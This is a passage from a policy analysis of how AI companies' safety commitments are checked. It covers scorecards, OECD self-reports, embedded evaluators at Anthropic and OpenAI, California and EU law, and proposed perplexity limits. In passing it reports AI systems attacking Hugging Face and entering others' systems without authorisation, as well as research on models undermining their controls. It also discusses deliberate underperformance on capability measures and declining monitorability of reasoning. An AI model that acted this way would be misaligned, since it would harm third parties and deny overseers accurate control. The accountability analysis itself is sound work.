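But every company can reason this way at once. As an invented example, suppose company A's safeguards block 90% of dangerous requests and company B's block 70%. A can relax to 80% and still be more protective than B. If B then drops to 60% to keep up, A can drop to 70%. A has blocked more than B throughout, but both are now less safe. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

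The Seoul text lets companies define their thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", a phrase broad enough to include the risk that rivals already pose. A clause about competitors looks like a breach because the text has no exception for competition, but a company can use this phrase to claim that it is honouring its promise to stop while changing what would trigger a stop. The Paris signatories had far less freedom, because no single donor could rewrite the indicators.

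Some revisions are sensible, since companies learn more about their models and what safeguards can do. Google DeepMind, for example, has extended its framework to cover manipulation and the risks of using a model inside the company. Outsiders need a record of what changed and why to tell such improvements from retreats. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a change log or a clear justification. Under the Seoul text, these omissions were a stronger ground for complaint than the weakening itself.

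A company that weakens a written promise may not behave worse. In the first half of 2026, after changing its policy, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities by itself. In June it released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the institute's reviewers, said in its summary of the index that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the frameworks, which still require some kind of approval before release. But the Mythos case does not show what Anthropic would do if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model, the situation its new policy wording addresses.

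### Grading the whole company

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than safety frameworks. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

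| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade in Winter 2025 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | D- | F |
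| Mistral | F (0.33) | – | D- | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities and could escape human control. Every company did better on sharing information than on existential safety. Aid donors showed a similar gap between openness and conduct. But part of the companies' gap may exist because any company can publish a document, while researchers do not yet know how to keep a much more capable system under control.

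The institute relies mainly on public information and has to assume that official company reports are truthful. It does not grade how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues also found the least evidence for the promise to make this investment, so neither scorecard can show whether companies are keeping it.

Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed on a grade or split over it. Some indicators concern policy views more than safety practice, such as a company's stance towards AI regulation and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. At least one reviewer leads a group that campaigns for regulation. The reviewers have real expertise, but a company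 that opposes regulation has some reason to think the assessment is biased against it.

### Did any scorecard change what companies do?

The index has appeared four times since November 2024, which makes it the best record of change over time. Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions, only Meta improved, while three kept the same grade and four fell. If the index strongly influenced companies, their grades should have improved more.

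The letter grades are a rough measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored within 0.05 points of the next grade up, and OpenAI's result is a C+ in the text of the index but a C in its table. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use, and the panel gained a member. OpenAI's grade fell although its framework had not changed. The reviewers may also expect more of companies as their models become more capable, in which case a company could improve and still get a lower grade.

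Some changes do look like responses to criticism. In December 2025 SaferAI found that few companies had an executive in charge of risk. By the following April, Meta's new framework made a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for carrying out its assessments, and Anthropic had promised its yearly outside review. But the EU's code of practice also asks companies to assign these responsibilities, and an Illinois law requires outside audits. The institute notes that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Criticism, regulation or both could have prompted the changes.

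The index lists progress at each company but does not attribute any of it to the grades. This is only weak evidence that the grades had no influence, since a company may prefer not to say that a critic changed its mind. Stelling and colleagues expect ratings to matter most where a company's reputation affects its hiring or its relations with regulators. That is plausible, and similar to how the Aid Transparency Index worked, but neither AI scorecard tests it.

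A ranking puts little pressure on a leader that weakens its commitments but still outperforms its competitors. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause about two months after the Winter 2025 index ranked it first. The reviewers condemned the change, yet in the next edition Anthropic still came first overall and received the best grade for its safety framework, because its competitors' frameworks were worse. Australia benefited in the same way in its 2025 DAC review.

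The index has most clearly affected what companies disclose. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey, and some of the answers were unflattering. OpenAI said that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Google DeepMind shared details of an unpublished internal whistleblowing policy. These answers gave outsiders new information but did not show that the companies had changed their practices.

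Companies can also stop answering the survey. xAI did not return it in 2026, for the first time since the first edition, and its rank fell from fourth to seventh. Answering is one of the indicators, so not answering may have lowered xAI's grade a little. But completing the survey would not have fixed the reviewers' main complaints, which were about the company's weak testing, its lack of clear decision-makers and harmful images generated by its Grok chatbot.

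A better test would compare rated and unrated companies over time, as Honig and Weaver did for aid agencies. Seven companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, have published safety frameworks but are not in the institute's index, so they could serve as a comparison group. The comparison would be imperfect because the institute mainly selects companies for the strength of their models, and those companies also attract the most attention from regulators and journalists. If the rated companies' frameworks improved faster, a researcher would still have to work out how much of the difference came from the grades.

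## Who else checks AI companies, and how independent are they?

Outside raters can score only what AI companies publish or choose to tell them, but other checks go further. The OECD collects companies' self-reports in a common format, two rival companies have tested each other's models, and since autumn 2026 outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. California and the European Union also have laws that make some of the companies' promises legally binding. Each check's independence depends largely on who pays for it, who chooses the questions, what the checker can see and who controls publication.

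### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The OECD, which governments fund, launched the Hiroshima reporting framework in February 2025 to monitor how organisations apply the G7 code of conduct. The OECD sets the questions and publishes the answers in full. Each organisation writes its own answers every year and attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks that each reporting organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has supplied working links. Unlike the examiners in DAC peer reviews, it does not verify the substance of the answers.

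The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for reporting late, giving false information or acting inconsistently with its answers. But the secretariat does not look for false answers, so a journalist, a rival or an employee would probably have to find them. The OECD says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance, so an organisation loses little if it is removed.

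The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), drew on 20 submissions. Nobody had verified the answers, so it could describe only what organisations said they did.

In May 2026 the OECD released a simpler version, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized companies, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it. The OECD's list (2026) includes the Paris transport operator RATP, the online clothes shop Zalando and a preparatory school. Only five of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments are on it: Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic and Google reported in the first round but are not on the list, though the OECD accepts reports at any time and does not require a pledge first.

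Wider participation may help smaller firms learn what good practice looks like, but it is weak evidence of whether the companies with the most dangerous models are keeping their promises. Mistral, for example, made the pledge without having published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

### Rivals as testers

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Each company used its own staff and safety tests, and wrote up its own findings. They tested the models through the interfaces sold to customers, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed.

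Both testers reported results unfavorable to their own models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, meaning that o3 behaved more as its developer intended. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, while its own models answered more often but made more mistakes.

Rival AI companies that test each other's models have the expertise to design hard tests, and each is likely to try things the other overlooked. Anthropic argued that these tests involve too many design choices for any single team to explore. But as in aid donors' peer reviews, each company may be lenient in the hope of similar treatment, and competitors also have a commercial motive to be harsh.

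The exercise covered models that were already on sale. Neither company examined how the other trained its models, used them internally or decided to release them, so the tests could not show whether either was following its safety framework. Access also depended on a competitor's goodwill. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two matters were unrelated.

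### Moving evaluators inside

Until recently, outside evaluators who wanted confidential information usually had to let the company approve what they published. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models and then decided which non-public facts the report could include.

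Pressure for stronger checks grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. An embedded assessor is an evaluator who works inside a company in this way, under agreed terms for publishing.

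Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving such access to a METR team. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms. OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with four assessors on different terms. One of them, the non-profit Transluce, gives enough detail for a comparison in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

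| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | A team that OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Who pays | METR, though Anthropic supplies offices and equipment | Transluce, though OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
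| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team has | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
| Company's control over the report | No veto, but it can remove information in categories set in advance | It can request removal of any non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
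| What the assessor may reveal about the terms | The access it really had, and whether it thinks a removal was justified | What it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |

Anthropic withholds details of model architecture from METR because METR also works with its competitors. It considers such details risky to leak and rarely relevant to safety, though it may share them when they are relevant. This seems reasonable, but Anthropic also has the final say on whether information falls into a category it can remove. If it used that power too broadly, the public would learn of it only from METR's statement.

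Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. Those at the lowest of its three levels see only what Anthropic considers necessary to answer a narrow question, and they need its approval to publish.

### What METR learned from access

METR's autumn reviews of Anthropic began before the October terms applied, but they show what an evaluator can learn from confidential evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review that METR published on 20 October, or to cut any part of it. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic cut nothing and that METR changed no conclusion after showing Anthropic the draft.

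METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models acting against their developers' intentions was low in mid-July. However, it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR had also read a private version of Anthropic's risk report, and examples missing from the public version led it to rate two kinds of risk higher than the public evidence suggested. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items.

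Two weeks later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR was an outsider with confidential data, and it assessed whether a company had crossed its own threshold, as the Seoul commitments envisaged, and publicly questioned the company's answer. Scorecards based on public documents can't draw on that evidence.

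The accompanying study shows how much a company can still limit what readers learn. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study and held about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and said it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three.

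METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

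Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that study. The October terms let it remove only information in categories set in advance, so future reports should keep more, depending on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories.

### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI published its principles for outside assessment in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles give a developer time to fix problems before an assessor publishes, and let the developer request redactions. A delay is easy to justify when a finding would help attackers, but for other findings it also gives the company time to prepare a response.

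Under the principles, assessors are invited to examine OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is safe enough, and to check whether staff followed the conditions in them. This comes closer to checking a promise than testing a finished model does. But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes separate projects, and no assessor has a general brief to check whether the company is keeping its commitments.

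METR has the most freedom of the four assessors within its project. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), and can set its own priorities there. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it isn't much of an outside check.

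The terms on conversations with staff are the most contested. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage anyone who wanted to report a broken promise quietly.

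Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

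Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's September promise. The published terms support both views. The promise was specific enough for outsiders to compare with what OpenAI delivered two months later, whereas many clauses in the safety frameworks are too vague to check this way.

The terms include one useful safeguard against redaction. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but part of the wider organisation, so nobody fully outside it receives the unredacted findings.

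### Money, friends and permission

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free use of their models. METR is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The Aid Transparency Index stopped for a while because it lacked a tiny fraction of that sum. METR can therefore financially afford to lose a company's goodwill, but it would lose access to that company's models.

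Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, directly. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic's definition of independence rules out evaluators that depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without the contract, but the staff who run the project still have an interest in keeping Anthropic as a client. In the long run, Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government to pay for evaluations, but it pays Accenture itself because neither kind of funding exists.

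Assessors' independence also depends on their social ties to the companies they assess. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

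METR's reviews are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. METR disagreed with Anthropic's reasons for thinking the risk was low and questioned its judgement about a threshold. But both concluded that the risk was low, which was the conclusion that mattered most commercially, so the reviews do not show what either would do if METR thought a profitable model was too dangerous to keep running.

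The objection that assessors need the company's permission is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those examiners. METR's contract with Anthropic may be enforceable while it lasts, but no law required Anthropic to sign it or requires it to sign another.

Even a completely independent assessor would lack agreed methods for checking AI companies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing", because companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Two honest experts could therefore read the same files and disagree. This is a good reason to publish as much of the evidence as possible, and it makes Anthropic's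 redactions a greater loss than they would be in a field with agreed methods.

### When a framework becomes binding

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes a company's own safety framework enforceable. It applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework on catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. In addition, they must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally.

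The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law fully covers, so the lawsuit and publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers, which gives the state a source of information that an assessor restricted to approved interviews may lack.

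The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, whatever their own policies say. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework with defined levels of risk, to give it to the European Commission's AI Office, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

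The Commission's power to fine these developers under the Act began on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and access to the model, so it decides what to examine and does not need a company's invitation. However, the public may see less than in California, because companies give their full frameworks to the AI Office and need not publish them.

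Both laws may reward companies for being vague. Suppose one company promises to finish outside testing before every release, and another says it "may consider" outside testing where appropriate. If both skip the tests, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so a careful lawyer would advise it to copy the second. The incentive is stronger in California because SB 53 lists topics that a framework must address but leaves most of the substance to the company. The European code sets more of the content, so an empty framework could itself violate the code.

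Some of the recent revisions fit this worry. Anthropic has a separate framework for legal compliance, which lets it make broader promises in a document it does not present as that framework. Within two months of SB 53 taking effect, it also dropped its binding commitment to pause.

But the timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and vague wording was already common before California could fine anyone for breaking a framework. Companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but this does not settle the question either, since a framework can become longer and less binding at the same time.

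An early dispute shows how much the wording of a company's framework can matter. In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the relevant passage ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also act independently over long periods.

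## How should follow-up on AI safety commitments be designed?

OpenAI and The Midas Project could disagree about GPT-5.3-Codex because nobody had settled before its release what OpenAI's framework required. Aid monitors have long tried to settle such questions in advance. But AI companies differ from aid donors in several ways that affect how far the lessons from aid apply.

### Where the comparison weakens

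The biggest difference between aid and AI is that AI has no equivalent of the partner country that receives the aid. That country's finance ministry keeps its own record of the aid it expects, and the OECD compared this record with the donors' figures to calculate the Paris indicator on budgets, one of the hardest to inflate. No outsider has a separate record of an AI company's test results. The lesson from aid still applies, but a scheme for AI would have to create that record, mainly by letting outsiders repeat some of the tests.

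There are a few partial substitutes. Customers know when they could first use a model, and organisations that a model breaks into have their own logs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other parties' systems without authorisation. Records from customers and these organisations can confirm release dates and accidents, but they don't show what a company found in its own tests.

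Competition weakens two other lessons. A donor that unties its aid when another does not gives up some contracts for its own firms, but it has no customers to lose, whereas an AI company that spends an extra month on testing might lose some. In the Grand Bargain, a few willing signatories got further than the full membership, but a small group of careful AI companies may only lose business to companies outside it. Peer review also transfers badly, because the examiners would come from rivals and see trade secrets. Competition does strengthen the case against collective targets like those of Paris. Under such targets, a company would bear any losses from its own restraint but share the credit with everyone, so each company needs its own score.

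Secrecy also matters more in AI than in aid. A donor that publishes its project budgets gives other donors little they could use against it, but a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief, and some test results would show rivals which methods work. The Aid Transparency Index succeeded by asking donors to publish information, which carried fairly little risk for them. That approach will work less well for AI companies, which will publish less, sometimes for good reasons. It is therefore more important to apply the lesson from climate aid that someone with access to the files should check at least a sample.

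Follow-up on AI safety commitments should be more frequent than the monitoring of aid pledges. The OECD thought it unreasonable to expect large changes from donors in less than five years, and it ran the Paris surveys two or three years apart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) counts 13 models in the series that OpenAI published, which begins with GPT-3.5 in 2022. That is roughly one every four months, so about six could appear between surveys held two years apart.

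Finding out late that a commitment was broken can also do more harm in AI than in aid. If a donor pays late, a clinic may go without drugs for months, which is serious, but the donor can pay on time the next year. A model that helps someone make a pathogen may do harm that nobody can undo. Averages are therefore less useful for tracking AI commitments. A donor that puts 90% of its aid on budget has done most of what it promised, but a company that tests nine models out of ten may have skipped the dangerous one. Owen Barder compared pushing on the Paris indicators to fiddling with a speedometer, and wanted to fix the causes of bad results instead. His criticism has less force for severe AI risks, because the result may be a disaster and a record of precautions is about all that anyone can measure beforehand.

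AI safety commitments are easier to monitor than aid pledges for two reasons. First, fewer parties need monitoring. METR last counted twelve companies with a published framework, whereas the last Paris survey covered 78 countries and territories, so the objection that monitoring costs too much is weaker here. Second, AI companies face courts and regulators. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, while Bena knew of no donor that had ever paid a penalty. If measurement changes behaviour mainly when it has consequences, as the Paris surveys suggest, it is more likely to work with AI companies. But lawyers will read every self-report as possible evidence against the company, so companies will probably be less frank than health donors, some of whom reported that they were going backwards.

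### Three indicators for one promise

The Seoul signatories promised to assess their models against risk thresholds. This invented example shows how a scheme could measure that promise. In one year, a company publishes a safety framework and releases six models. For three of them, it publishes results against its thresholds before release, and an outsider checks two of those three.

| Indicator | Calculation | Score |
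|---|---|---|
| The company has published a framework | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |
| It published results against its thresholds before release | 3 ÷ 6 | 50% |
| An outsider has checked those results | 2 ÷ 6 | 33% |

Averaging the three scores would give 61% and hide the useful finding that the company did worse as the task became harder. A company that published a framework and then ignored it would still average 33%.

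Dividing by all six releases removes the company's incentive to report less. The company might prefer to divide the two checked results by the three it reported, for a score of 67%, but it could then have scored 100% by withholding the one result that nobody checked.

The first indicator is the easiest to meet on paper. A company can publish a framework that describes every threshold as "severe" and every response as something it may consider. It can also publish a good framework, receive the point and weaken the text a few months later. To guard against vague wording, the scheme could give two outsiders the same test results and ask each whether the model had crossed the threshold. If they disagree because of the wording, the framework should not count. An archive of dated versions, kept by someone other than the company, would reveal any later weakening.

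The second indicator depends on what counts as a release. Suppose the company relabels two of its three unreported models as updates to older ones. It now has four releases, and its score rises from 50% to 75% without any extra testing. The third indicator also rises, from 33% to 50%. Donors could raise their scores for using partner countries' finance systems in a similar way, by moving money out of the category that the OECD counted. The scheme should count every new set of weights that customers can use, whatever the company calls it, and take the dates from public announcements. Some new weights will involve only trivial changes, and exempting them would require a technical cut-off that the company does not choose.

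A company could also test an early version of a model and release a later, more capable one. A digital fingerprint of the weights would let an assessor confirm that the tested and released models are the same, without revealing anything about the model. The company could also raise a threshold just before publishing the results, so the thresholds in force when testing began should apply. Half-hearted testing is the hardest trick to catch, because a company that makes little effort to draw out a dangerous ability can honestly report that it didn't find one. Only an outsider who reruns some of the tests, with the time and tools to try harder, is likely to notice.

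The third indicator needs to define what counts as checking, because otherwise an afternoon spent reading a summary would qualify. The company could also offer its two least worrying models for checking. The assessor should therefore choose which releases to examine, and report how long it had, what it saw and what the company refused to show.

A check may also produce an unfavourable verdict. In May METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. This review would still count in Anthropic's favour under the third indicator, and it should, because companies would look for lenient assessors if only favourable verdicts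 counted. But the scheme should print the verdict beside the score.

A follow-up report should list the models each company released as well as its score, because a company that released five small models and one frontier model could report on only the small ones and still score 83%.

None of the three indicators covers the most important promise in the Seoul text, which is to hold back a model if the company cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Only a model that crosses a threshold tests that promise, and this may happen once in several years, so a percentage would mean little. A list of every crossing and what the company did next would be a better record. An empty list could mean that the company's models are safe or that its thresholds are very high.

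### A limit on how well models predict text

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that leaves much less to the reader's judgement than the word "severe" does. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next token (a word or piece of a word) as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. The calculation uses the probability *p* that the model gave to each of the *N* tokens that really came next:

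perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

A lower figure means better prediction. The expression inside the outer brackets is the log-perplexity, also called the loss. OpenAI measures it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), a commentary of the same title, quotes its two principles. The first calls for "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and the second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) restates the plan. Developers would each adopt common limits based on loss and other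 measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

As an indicator, this has advantages over the Seoul thresholds. Every company would report the same kind of number, and it would be available before release because a company can calculate it before the later stages of training. Pachocki has also provided a baseline by publishing OpenAI's past figures, even though this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

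But the baseline is OpenAI's own. Cotra and colleagues note that the company measured its models on text from its own codebase, so outsiders cannot reproduce the figures. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that scores also vary with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and that OpenAI admits its test set was small. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading companies. It would have to stay secret, because a company close to a limit would want its model to do badly, whereas the usual worry is that a company will train its model to do well on a test.

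A developer can easily make a model score badly on perplexity on purpose. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gave Z no probability at all, its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contained one. An auditor would spot that at once, but a company could be subtler. In an invented example, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If its developer makes it give 1% of those tokens a probability of one in a million, its perplexity rises to about 4.5, although it predicts the other 99% as well as before.

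To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to reveal what the developer had hidden. They would still face borderline cases where the developer had acted in good faith. For example, a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once because this works better, which would make the old measure harder to apply.

Even an accurate figure misses much of what makes a model capable. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives numbers for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. The later o3 scored 149, also with a loss close to GPT-4o's. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than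 o3 but scored only 137. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a given perplexity, their capability rose about half as fast as the frontier of such models did, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that those models may behave differently, especially once companies have no other way to improve.

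Kaplan worries that companies would then put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models behavior nobody intended. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to make AI safer could therefore push developers towards the riskier stage of training.

The condition for lifting a limit is vaguer than the limit. A company that decides for itself when its monitoring is good enough can go past the limit whenever it likes. Gizmodo reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra showed a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning how well people can follow a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. So if OpenAI applied the condition strictly, it might have to wait some time, and it would have a strong commercial reason to define the condition loosely.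 To prevent that, developers would need to name the test, the passing score and the people who run the test before anyone reaches the limit. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki did not name anyone to judge compliance.

Limits would also need frequent review. On the figures that Cotra and colleagues give, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A limit set 0.05 below today's best model would have lasted more than two years at the old pace but would last about four months at the new one. (The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the change of pace may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.)

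A published limit would give critics something definite to cite, as the Paris targets did, so Downes goes too far in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Larsen and colleagues worry that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force, and that a company that broke it, or waited until others relaxed it, could then catch up very quickly. They would therefore restrict work on new methods too. They still think a limit on perplexity alone would be better than nothing, because developers could improve the standard over time and outsiders would probably notice gross cheating.

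Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the danger but much harder to measure. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. Publishing all four measures makes sense because each helps readers interpret the others. If a company's loss stays flat while its capability score rises, outsiders know that the gains came from later stages of training. Similarly, the count of project offices in Egypt became more informative once readers could compare it with donors' use of the finance systems.

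On the present evidence, companies should publish their loss figures now and should not rely on a limit until someone else can calculate those figures. Publication has already spread a little. Anthropic released its own curve twelve days after Pachocki's post and four days after Don't Worry About the Vase publicly called on it to do so, though it may have been planning to anyway.

### What a scheme has to decide

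Six companies have already agreed to the outline of a checking system. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Mascellino describes it, each company should have internal controls, a separate internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems found. The accord imposes no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the White House meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to settle the details of the checks. In aid, whether donors had met a target depended on details such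 as how the OECD added up budget figures.

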